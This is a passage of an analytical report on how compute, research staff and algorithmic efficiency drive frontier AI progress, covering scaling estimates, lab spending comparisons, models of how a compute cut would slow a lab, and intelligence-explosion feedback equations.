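The equation for A is Jones's, so algorithms settle into growing at ε/β times the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, both grow at the same rate g. Substituting these rates gives

growth rate of h = γ(1 + ε/β)g.

γ could change as systems improve, but the horizon and research compute had each grown at a constant rate, so γ must have been constant too. The horizon is therefore proportional to (AX)^γ, and the rule of proportional growth rates holds for as long as γ stays constant.

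The two trends alone can't show that compute caused the progress. Any two quantities that grow exponentially have growth rates in a constant ratio, whether or not one drives the other. OpenAI's compute series also involves guesswork. Whitfill and colleagues built it from the organisation's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, then converted dollars into computing operations using assumptions about chips, their prices and how fully OpenAI used them.

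As a further check, they compared models that used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, drawn from two families whose members differ mainly in size, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. For most of the comparison, they inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at the same slope in both families.

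The study had 30 data points. Each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, but all shared one slope. That slope explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906), but the trend flattened for the largest models. One reason may be that Meta trained every Llama size on the same amount of text, so the largest model had too little data for its size. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training error, the R² rose to 0.949.

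The estimated γ was about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute multiplies the horizon by a little under three. The relationship held reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive, because it comes from only two model families and some flattening remains. It also tests only one of their equations, since comparing models with the same algorithms can't show that experiment compute produces better algorithms. Better algorithms account for about half of the horizon's growth if ε/β is 0.95, an estimate they cite for OpenAI.

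They combine their γ with the growth of METR's horizon and of training compute to estimate that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

The main forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumes that compute keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that. On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems that complete one-month tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and those that complete them 80 percent of the time arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests. Permanently slower growth delays each later milestone by more than the one before, unlike a one-time cut to a growing budget.

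Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative. When they let γ fall as compute rises, to allow for the flattening, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. They also assume that compute limits research more than human or AI labour does.

### The speed-up since 2024

If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months after GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, it would have reached a 40-hour work week around October 2027. METR's November results indicate that GPT-6 Astra reached about that level in September 2026, 13 months early, though METR used a different set of tasks.

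This doesn't test the predicted slowdown, since compute growth wasn't projected to slow until about 2028. But if the horizon's growth is proportional to compute growth, compute growth should have sped up when the horizon's did. The horizon's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6, so a lab that used to quadruple its compute every year would now have to multiply it by about 15 each year.

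Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. TechSpot puts the company's research and development spending at $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, a 2.5-fold increase. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026), citing the Financial Times, also puts the 2025 figure above $19 billion. In May, Epoch AI expected compute at OpenAI and Anthropic to grow roughly fourfold again in 2026, but cautioned that the data were too sparse to establish a stable trend.

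Across the industry, growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that the largest single data centre has doubled in capacity every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic is a possible exception to the slowdown, since its spending on research, training and internal use grew nearly fivefold in the year to mid-2026.

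Compute for post-training did grow much faster. Pre-training teaches a model to predict large amounts of text, and post-training then improves its behaviour and skills. Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Researchers then found ways to train reasoning models that made extra post-training unusually effective. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from a hundredth of pre-training compute to equal it in eight months.

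Labs could therefore speed up progress without speeding up the growth of their total compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the change looks like a sudden rise in A, the efficiency of algorithms. This makes the rule less reliable over short periods, because a single discovery can change the rate of progress while compute growth stays steady. The change doesn't show that compute was unimportant, since finding and developing the new methods still took experiments.

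According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain the growth of this kind of post-training for at most one or two years. As of November 2026, METR still found rapid growth in the time horizon. Either post-training had more room to grow than the companies expected, or other improvements have since sustained progress.

A slowdown in total compute is still likely to provide a better test. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if annual spending on chips and data centres more than doubled each year, from a level that may already be $1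 trillion.

### How much performance comes from scale

A comparison of hundreds of models gives another estimate of how much compute matters. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

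ln(y/(1 − y)) = b·log₁₀(X) + period effect + company effect + remainder.

y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for random guessing, and X is again training compute. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The period effect captures progress shared by the whole field, and the company effect captures how well a developer's models perform given their compute and release date. The remainder covers everything else about a particular model.

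Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Dividing any other effect by 0.79 gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have had the same effect. By this measure, shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient.

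Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to scale. Across all 809 models, however, scale explains only 32 percent of the differences, and 47 percent remains unexplained. Company effects explain 14 to 18 percent, and as much as 34 percent in narrower samples.

These percentages measure different things. For the frontier, Mertens and colleagues calculated how much of the best model's score came from its compute at the start and end of the period. The share was 77 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5. The figure for company effects describes differences across all the models, many of which used similar amounts of compute. A 60-fold advantage in efficiency can determine which of two similar-sized models is better, but it matters less when one model used 5,000 times as much compute as the other.

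The gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 breaks down as follows. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Company advantage | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual models | −1.3 |
| Total, from a score of 30 percent to 85 percent | +2.5 |

The estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, about 4 × 10^27 operations, may be much too high. It is eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, although Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train. If the two models used the same amount of compute, compute rose about 630-fold instead of 5,000-fold, and scale would contribute 2.2 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the gain. Scale also remained the main factor when Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose size they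 had taken from such outside estimates.

Scale matters much less for reducing the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The compute needed for a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold over the period among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Even within one company, models near the bottom of the efficiency ranking would have needed 41 times as much compute to match the performance of models near the top.

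These results cover only the compute used in a model's final training run, not the experiments that led to it, so they don't measure how much faster a lab improves when its research budget grows. The study also excludes reasoning models, so it can't show whether scale explained as much of the progress after those models appeared.

### Labs with smaller budgets

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Epoch AI illustrates how this could happen with a lab that spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With newer post-training methods, the lab could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model because rivals were catching up and post-training a larger one would have taken too much time and too much compute for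 experiments.

This is evidence against predicting a model's ability from training compute alone, but it doesn't show that progress became cheaper for OpenAI overall. The company's total research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Its estimates are 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, two Chinese developers with much smaller budgets.

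Comparing companies comes closer to testing the effect of a budget at a given time. If every lab worked alone and progressed in proportion to its resources, a lab with a smaller budget would trail the leader by a predictable amount. Suppose all research budgets grow fourfold a year. A lab with a quarter of the leader's budget spends today what the leader spent a year ago, so it makes the same progress a year later. In general, a lab with a fraction q of the leader's budget is ln(1/q)/ln 4 years behind.

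Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. Epoch AI treats this as Anthropic's research compute costs, which were about 46 percent of OpenAI's projected total. Z.ai reported $216 million for the year to mid-2025, about 4 percent of what OpenAI spent in 2024. The table compares the predicted lags with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Lab | Predicted lag behind OpenAI | Observed lag behind OpenAI |
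|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 months | about 2 months |
| Z.ai | 27 months | 8 months |

Anthropic's observed lag is a little under two months. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, and the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year. On software engineering, Anthropic's model led by 167 to 164. Z.ai's observed lag is about eight months, from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 to the release of GLM-5.1, which almost matched GPT-5's score, in April 2026.

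These comparisons are rough. The spending figures cover different periods, the budgets haven't all grown at the same rate, and OpenAI may spend more of its research money on products that don't raise its ECI score. The uncertainty in the scores is also larger than Anthropic's two-point gap. But an error of a few months in the predicted lag can't explain why Z.ai is only eight months behind.

Diminishing returns to resources can't explain it either, because the predicted lag doesn't depend on ε. A lab can follow more closely only by using its resources better than the leader did or getting outside help.

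Followers can get a lot of help from leading developers' work. Denain and Wu note that followers learn what works from publications and rumours, and can study a leading model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it. They can also train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Even knowing that something is possible saves a follower from spending on other ideas.

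If followers need fewer experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's. Leaving out MiniMax's video models would lower its share to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question.

A simple model shows what copying does to the link between budget and progress. Suppose a leader gains v points a year on the ECI, while a follower gains u points a year from its own research. The follower also closes its gap D by copying, at a rate of mD points a year. The gap stops changing when the two labs gain points at the same speed:

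D = (v − u)/m.

Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year (v = 14), the follower's own research adds 1.4 points a year (u = 1.4), and m is chosen so that the gap is 8 points. The follower's progress then depends more on the leader's budget than on its own. Halving the follower's research output widens the gap only to about 8.4 points, an extra 12 days at the leader's pace. Halving the leader's pace shrinks the gap to 3.6 points and eventually slows the follower to 7 points a year as well.

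Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points in 2026, equivalent to a lag of four months. Its earlier estimate was 7 points and three months. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, with an average of seven.

The lag also depends on the test. On cybersecurity, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in October 2026. A follower may look closer than it is if its developer has trained it for popular benchmarks. It may also look further behind than it is. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky result, which favours closed models if evaluators test more of them.

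An industry-wide spending cut would leave every lab with fewer discoveries to borrow, so the small gaps between companies don't show that such a cut would have little effect.

### Spending and a test that stops at 100

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that AI research has diminishing returns. He measures progress by scores on MMLU, an older and easier multiple-choice test than MMLU-Pro. By his figures, annual research and development spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the annual gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

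The smaller gain doesn't show that progress slowed, because scores can't exceed 100 and a model at 90 can gain at most 10 points. If the 16.1-point gain took the best score from 44 to about 60, and the 3.6-point gain took it from 90 to 93.6, the earlier gain would have eliminated 29 percent of the remaining errors. The later one would have eliminated 36 percent, which is more progress by that measure.

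Mertens and colleagues' equation produces the same effect. A tenfold increase in compute raises a score of 50 percent to 69, but a score of 90 percent only to 95. The gain in log-odds is the same in both cases, while the gain in points falls from 19 to 5. Other measures also show substantial progress in 2025, despite the impression that it nearly stopped. The leading time horizon rose from 40 minutes to three hours between December 2024 and August 2025.

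El Louadi's broader claim is easier to defend without MMLU. Resources have grown enormously, while the time needed to double the horizon has fallen by only about half, so each doubling has taken far more resources than the one before. But El Louadi's data on spending and test scores can't show whether a low ε or a high β is responsible.

An older forecast from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had a similar problem. It reported that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65 to 75 percent. A $1 billion model would reach about 80 percent, and a $1 trillion model 90 percent. Part of that flattening comes from the ceiling at 100 percent, but the gains still shrink when converted to log-odds, which have no ceiling. They fall from 0.48 for the first tenfold increase in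 spending to 0.29 for the next.

CSET found that record pass rates had already exceeded all these figures, because users had developed better ways to apply existing models. The forecast varied the computing budget but kept the methods fixed, so it underestimated what researchers could achieve with the same money.

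## Estimates of how much a large cut would slow an organisation

All the labs in that record had growing resources. No frontier lab has lost most of its compute and then worked for years with what was left, so estimates of the effect rely on models and researchers' judgement.

A modified version of the AI Futures Model gives the most detailed estimate. The AI Futures Project built the original to forecast when AI systems will automate AI research. In the modified version, a lab whose research compute is cut to a tenth advances about six times more slowly than a lab that keeps all of it, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. Neither lab's compute grows afterwards. Research compute here covers experiments, AI systems that do research, and final training runs, all cut by the same proportion.

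The slowdown would be tenfold under strict proportionality and 3.2-fold, slightly below the interval, with Gan's ε of one half.

### What a lab keeps after the cut

A lab that loses 90 percent of its chips still has its best model, and can use it and train it further. Many forecasting models represent this badly because they define capability as all the training compute a lab has ever used, multiplied by the efficiency of today's algorithms. If the cut applies to that total, capability immediately falls tenfold, as though the lab had to retrain everything with a tenth of the compute. If the total stays as it was, each new algorithm improves even training runs finished years ago. The cut then slows progress by about half or less, because the total barely matters while algorithms keep improving.

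The modified model avoids both errors by counting each unit of compute at the efficiency of the algorithms in use when the lab spent it. If X is training compute per year and A is the efficiency of algorithms, then

dC/dt = AX.

The percentage growth rate of capability is G = AX/C, so it falls tenfold at once when X does. It then changes according to

dG/dt = G × (growth rate of A + growth rate of X − G).

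If X stays constant after the cut, G rises as long as algorithms improve faster than capability, because the lab uses better and better algorithms for its new training. G levels off when algorithms and capability improve at the same rate.

For example, suppose algorithms improve tenfold a year, capability has been rising at the same rate, and the cut makes algorithms improve 2.5 times more slowly. Suppose also that algorithms don't get harder to improve.

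| Time since the cut | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 percent |
| 1 year | 18 percent |
| 2 years | 27 percent |
| 3 years | 34 percent |
| Long run | 40 percent |

Without the cut, the lab would have made its next tenfold gain in capability in one year. With the cut, that gain takes 3.9 years, and the next tenfold gain takes 2.6. The cut therefore slows progress towards nearby milestones more than it slows progress in the long run.

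The model treats training as one continuous run. Real labs sometimes start again with a new design, and a lab with a tenth of the compute would then have to rebuild its capability from nothing much more slowly, so a cut would probably slow a lab somewhat more than the model implies.

### From research effort to overall slowdown

Research effort is the combined input of experiments and researchers into better algorithms. Let ρ be the factor by which the cut reduces research effort. ρ is less than 10 because of the diminishing returns that ε measures. As in Jones's equation, the growth rate of A is research effort divided by A^β.

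N is the number of times slower the lab becomes, comparing it with the uncut lab at the same capability. Lower research effort contributes a factor of ρ. But the lab with less compute also has better algorithms at each level of capability, since it needed them to get there with less training. Having used up more of the easy improvements, it finds the next ones harder. If its algorithms are b times as efficient as the other lab's, then

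N = ρ·b^β.

Once the pace has settled, A and C grow at the same rate, so that rate equals AX/C. At a given C, the lab with the cut has a tenth of the training compute and grows N times more slowly, which means that b = 10/N. Substituting this and solving for N gives

N = (ρ·10^β)^(1/(1+β)).

If β is 0, N equals ρ. If β is very large, algorithms hardly improve whatever the lab does, so progress comes almost entirely from raw compute and N approaches 10.

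If we write ρ as 10^ε, the formula becomes N = 10^((ε+β)/(1+β)). The exponent is the overall elasticity of the pace with respect to research compute, and it lies between ε and 1. The table shows N for several combinations of ε and β.

| ε | Fall in research effort (ρ) | N if β = 0.2 | N if β = ½ | N if β = 1 | N if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5-fold | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
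| 0.7 | 5-fold | 5.6 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

A sixfold slowdown corresponds to an overall elasticity of 0.78, and the interval from 3.5 to 8 corresponds to elasticities from 0.54 to 0.90. If the same elasticity held for small cuts, a lab with a fixed amount of research compute that moved 10 percent of it elsewhere would progress 10 percent more slowly at first, and eventually about 8 percent more slowly.

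The model's estimate that ten times as much experiment compute would raise research effort about 2.5-fold today (an ε of 0.4) comes from interviews and polls of AI researchers. That value alone would usually give a slowdown of less than sixfold. The median is higher because it applies to a later period, when AI systems do much of the research and are more limited by experiment compute. For a cut two years before AI can take over a lab's coding, the median is about fivefold. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. If it is improving quickly, β is probably low, and the lab with less compute can make up more of the loss with better algorithms.

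A simpler calculation gives nearly the same elasticity. If the pace of research is proportional to the square root of experiment compute and the fourth root of the number of automated researchers, a lab with a fifth of both would be 5^0.75, or 3.3, times slower. Exponents derived from an earlier survey for the scenario *AI 2027* are 0.43 for compute and 0.32 for researchers, which also add up to 0.75. These exponents are weak confirmation, since they rely on the same kind of expert guess.

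These slowdowns last only while compute stays frozen, since a lab whose compute keeps growing eventually makes up for the cut. Losing that growth can delay a lab more than losing most of its chips. In the AI Futures Model, with one forecaster's settings, AI takes over a lab's coding in 2030. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039, which makes the wait from then four times as long. If they stop growing at the start of 2029, the wait from then increases only from about 1.2 years to 2.2, because much of the compute is already in place.

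### Whether staff can replace compute

A lab that lost its chips might keep its researchers, who could plan experiments more carefully or find ways to run smaller ones. Economists measure how well one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ percent more compute per researcher. A common model of research effort is

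F = (½E^z + ½L^z)^(1/z), where z = 1 − 1/σ.

E is experiment compute and L is the number of researchers, both set to 1 before the cut. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(EL). When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result, however large the other input is.

The table shows the effect of losing 90 percent of either input. The overall slowdowns assume that β is ½ and that the lab's remaining resources stay constant.

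| σ | Fall in research effort, either cut | Overall slowdown, compute cut | Overall slowdown, staff cut | Staff needed to restore research effort after the compute cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.2-fold | 3.6-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 4.6-fold | 2.2-fold | 10 times as many |
| 0.83 | 3.6-fold | 5.1-fold | 2.4-fold | about 80 times as many |
| 0.7 | 4.2-fold | 5.6-fold | 2.6-fold | no number is enough |
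| 0 | 10-fold | 10-fold | 4.6-fold | no number is enough |

Cutting compute slows a lab more than cutting staff because the lab also needs compute for training. For small cuts, σ hardly matters. Losing 10 percent of either compute or staff reduces research effort by about 5 percent at any σ from 0.7 to 2.58.

The equal weights in the formula may overstate how much staff numbers matter. The AI Futures Model assumes that a hundredfold increase in coding labour would only double research effort. If the same relationship holds for cuts, a lab left with a tenth of its coders would lose about 29 percent of its research effort, compared with 60 percent for a lab left with a tenth of its experiment compute. Coders are only part of a lab's staff, though, and losing the people who decide what to test could do more harm.

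### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

Companies' spending can be used to estimate σ. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper while AI researchers' salaries stayed roughly constant. If compute were a poor substitute for researchers, companies would have spent a shrinking share of their money on it, because each researcher could use only a limited amount. Data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek show no such decline. Fitting the formula to these companies gives a σ of 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, which rises to 0.68 after allowing for guesswork in the data. At that value of σ, researchers could substitute for lost compute fairly easily.

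The answer reverses if the input is measured in experiments rather than computing operations. Leading models have grown so much that an experiment near their size costs more than it used to, even though each operation costs less. A company that spends more of its budget on something as its price rises probably can't do without it. Replacing E with the number of near-frontier experiments gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in this model, but the standard error of 0.18 means the true value could be 0. In that case, adding researchers would achieve nothing without enough near-frontier experiments.

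The estimates therefore differ on which price companies were responding to. There is some reason to prefer the version with experiments, because the size of training runs helps to explain how much compute companies bought per researcher, which it shouldn't if only raw compute mattered. But both versions assume that research compute was the same multiple of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments almost constant, so the estimate for them could be badly wrong. The staff figures also include people who don't do research.

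Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against a strict bottleneck, in response to Epoch AI, which had pointed to a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that σ and a fixed amount of compute, software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today, however many researchers a lab added and however clever they were. Forethought finds any ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, because unlimited researchers could choose better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early, and factories mostly lack such options. It prefers a σ of roughly 0.83 to 1, which puts the ceiling at about 30 times today's pace or higher.

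It also argues that the manufacturing figures don't carry over well, because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they mostly measure how firms adjust in the short run. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because firms invent methods that suit their mix of inputs. By the same reasoning, a lasting cut would slow a lab most at the start and less once its staff had reorganised their work.

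Forethought replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments each year over the past decade. Yet algorithms kept improving at the same rate. This is a good argument against σ being close to 0 for near-frontier experiments, though it doesn't show that researchers can learn enough from experiments of any size.

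Most of these arguments concern a lab that gains researchers while its compute stays fixed, not one that loses compute. Human staff remain after a cut in chips, but automated researchers run on those chips, so a lab that depends on them loses research labour as well as compute. This is one reason the tenfold cut in the AI Futures Model slows progress so much.

The quality of the remaining staff may matter more than their number. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, who compared a lab where everyone is as good as its median employee with one where everyone is as good as its best. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast in the second lab. The sample is very small, but a staff cut that drove out the strongest researchers could slow progress much more than the formula would predict.

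### The SlowCorp comparison

Another way to judge the value of staff is to imagine a lab with plenty of compute and very little human work, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt does in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025). His SlowCorp has as much total compute as an ordinary future lab, NormalCorp, but has to use it all in a week.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp |
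|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 |
| Quality of staff | all at the median of today's frontier labs | similar to today's frontier labs after rapid hiring |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million |

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in algorithms in at most about a tenth of a year. SlowCorp has about 1/260 of NormalCorp's staff time. If this explained the whole tenfold difference in speed, the elasticity of progress with respect to staff time would be about 0.4, and a lab with a tenth of the staff time would progress 2.6 times more slowly. The elasticity would be lower if SlowCorp's weaker staff explained part of the difference, and higher if NormalCorp needed much less than a tenth of a year.

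His main aim is to argue that a lab with huge numbers of fast automated researchers would speed up greatly. He guesses that a lab would speed up about 20-fold if it had 50 times as many researchers, each with 50 times as long to work and all as good as the best people alive. He argues that anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled should find such a speed-up believable.

Greenblatt discusses several reasons why cuts and increases might not have equal and opposite effects. A farm with a hundredth of its water would grow much less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much would gain little. Likewise, if AI companies have already balanced their spending on chips and people, a cut to either would hurt more than an equal increase would help. He doubts that this makes a large difference, because the compute used for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without an obvious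 change in how useful it is. With σ at 0.83, the substitution formula produces a moderate asymmetry, as ten times the compute raises research effort 2.8-fold and a tenth of the compute lowers it 3.6-fold. Polls of researchers about extra compute could therefore understate the effect of losing it.

In the comments, one reader objected that research methods have developed around the current ratio of people to chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee and no established way to use them. If labour had always been that scarce, labs would have automated the tuning of models and designed training runs that finish in a day. A lab that had developed under those conditions would do far better than an ordinary lab suddenly put in SlowCorp's position, but the reader couldn't guess how much better. The objection also applies to real budget cuts. A lab that learns of a cut a year ahead can change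 its methods first, and should lose less than a lab that loses its chips without warning.

Some readers thought the number of experiments near the size of the best models limits progress more than total compute does. Ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, and one reader guessed that developers usually test new training algorithms within a factor of 100 of the final run's compute. Greenblatt replied that a lab could aim for a smaller final model, which would let it run many experiments near that size. A lab cut to a tenth of its compute could do the same, but it would give up the gains from larger training runs.

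SlowCorp's single week also complicates the comparison, because ordinary training runs take longer. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore this, but one reader said he couldn't, and that his answer was mostly due to slow data transfer between chips. The tenfold guess is best read as one informed person's view that labour matters a great deal, even when compute is abundant.

### What researchers say about halved inputs

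*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a survey that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The 2,778 participants had all published at six leading AI venues, and they made up 15 percent of the researchers contacted. Most questions went to random subsets of participants. For one question, they estimated how much slower AI progress would have been if only half as much of a given input had been available over the past decade. The inputs were researcher effort, funding, work on training datasets, progress in algorithms, and the falling cost of computing.

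Halving all resources would slow progress by 50 percent if ε is 1 and by 29 percent if ε is one half, and halving a single input should slow it less. The participants expected a substantial slowdown from each of the five inputs, with the largest from computing costs and the smallest from researcher effort and algorithms, but they disagreed widely about the size. Grace and colleagues think the fairly even spread across inputs is evidence against the common belief that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress.

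The question's wording makes it hard to compare computing with the other inputs. Participants had to imagine the cost of computing falling about half as far on a logarithmic scale. If computing actually became 100 times cheaper over the period, they had to imagine it becoming only ten times cheaper, so that the same money would buy a tenth as much at the end. That is a much larger change than halving a staff, so computing's first place doesn't show that a lab would lose more by halving its compute than by halving its number of researchers.

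Grace and colleagues received more answers of 0 or 100 percent than they expected, and suspect that some participants misunderstood the question. The question was also about the whole field, so the answers probably overstate the loss for a single lab that can copy its rivals.

A CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers suggests that talent is scarcer than compute. More respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority for extra funding and as a limit on which projects they pursued. But these researchers mostly have enough compute for the projects they choose, so their answers show how they would use a little more funding and not how a frontier lab would fare if it suddenly lost nine-tenths of its chips.

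*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) asked experts about the opposite extreme, unlimited computing resources, and 51.2 percent expected these to at least double the rate of progress. With a constant elasticity, unlimited compute would make progress infinitely fast, so a finite answer implies that something else, such as the supply of researchers, would become the limit. In the substitution formula with equal weights, a ceiling of double the current pace corresponds to a σ of ½, and cutting compute to a tenth would then reduce research effort 5.5-fold. A higher ceiling would mean a higher σ and a smaller loss. The experts answered before AI systems could do any substantial part of the research, so they had reason to expect that people would become the bottleneck.

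## When capability increases the resources behind research

The calculations so far assume the lab decides the budget. But a more capable AI system can earn more revenue to spend on research, and it can do part of the research itself. R then depends on C, so progress this year adds to next year's resources.

The simplest assumption is that resources are proportional to capability, R = nC, where n is the amount of resources that each point of capability brings in. The two laws become

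linear: dC/dt = aR = anC

exponential: dC/dt = aRC = anC².

If k stands for an, the linear law has turned into the exponential law, dC/dt = kC, and the exponential law has turned into dC/dt = kC². To solve the new equation, divide both sides by C² and add up over time. This gives 1/C₀ − 1/C = kt, or

C = C₀/(1 − kC₀t).

The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(kC₀), so capability becomes infinite then. The table uses the lab that starts at a capability of 100 and initially gains 20 points a year on $100 million.

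| Year | Linear law, fixed budget | Linear law, budget proportional to capability | Exponential law, budget proportional to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 122 | 125 |
| 2 | 140 | 149 | 167 |
| 3 | 160 | 182 | 250 |
| 4 | 180 | 223 | 500 |
| 4.5 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 272 | infinite |

In the last column, the first doubling takes two and a half years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. The budget doubles along with capability, reaching $1 billion per year after four and a half years. It would exceed all the money in the world before the five years are up, so the assumption that R is proportional to C has to fail before then.

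With diminishing returns and harder ideas, the pace is aR^ε·C^(1−β). Substituting R = nC makes it proportional to C^r, where

r = 1 − β + ε.

Growth is faster than exponential if r is above 1, which requires ε to be larger than β. Capability that initially grows at rate G₀ then becomes infinite after 1/((r − 1)G₀) years. At 20 percent a year, that takes 5 years if r is 2 and 50 years if r is 1.1. By Bloom and colleagues' estimates, ε/β is about 5 for chip density and about 0.3 for the American economy. With feedback of this strength, chip density would therefore grow faster than exponentially, while growth in the wider economy would slow.

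### Bostrom's equation

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more mental work a system can do as a result of trying to improve itself.

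The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea into an equation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, describes optimisation power as the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter with that effort. In Jones's equation, R^ε corresponds to optimisation power, and recalcitrance is proportional to C^(β−1).

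*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) works out two cases in which outside researchers supply some of the effort and the system itself supplies the rest, with its contribution rising linearly with its intelligence. Intelligence grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, but growth approaches linear if recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence. These cases correspond to β = 1 and β = 2, with ε = 1 in both.

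Benthall then argues that recalcitrance does rise, at least for prediction, which he considers part of any intelligent task. A system can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, by starting from better assumptions, or by using better data. But accuracy has an upper limit, hardware limits speed, and a system can't improve its starting assumptions without data. It can only get more hardware or data from the outside world. He concludes that a system can't cause an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own software.

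These limits exist, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far away they are. If software is now becoming at least three times as efficient each year, it was well short of its limits a year ago. His argument does support treating chips and data as separate inputs that a lab has to buy.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

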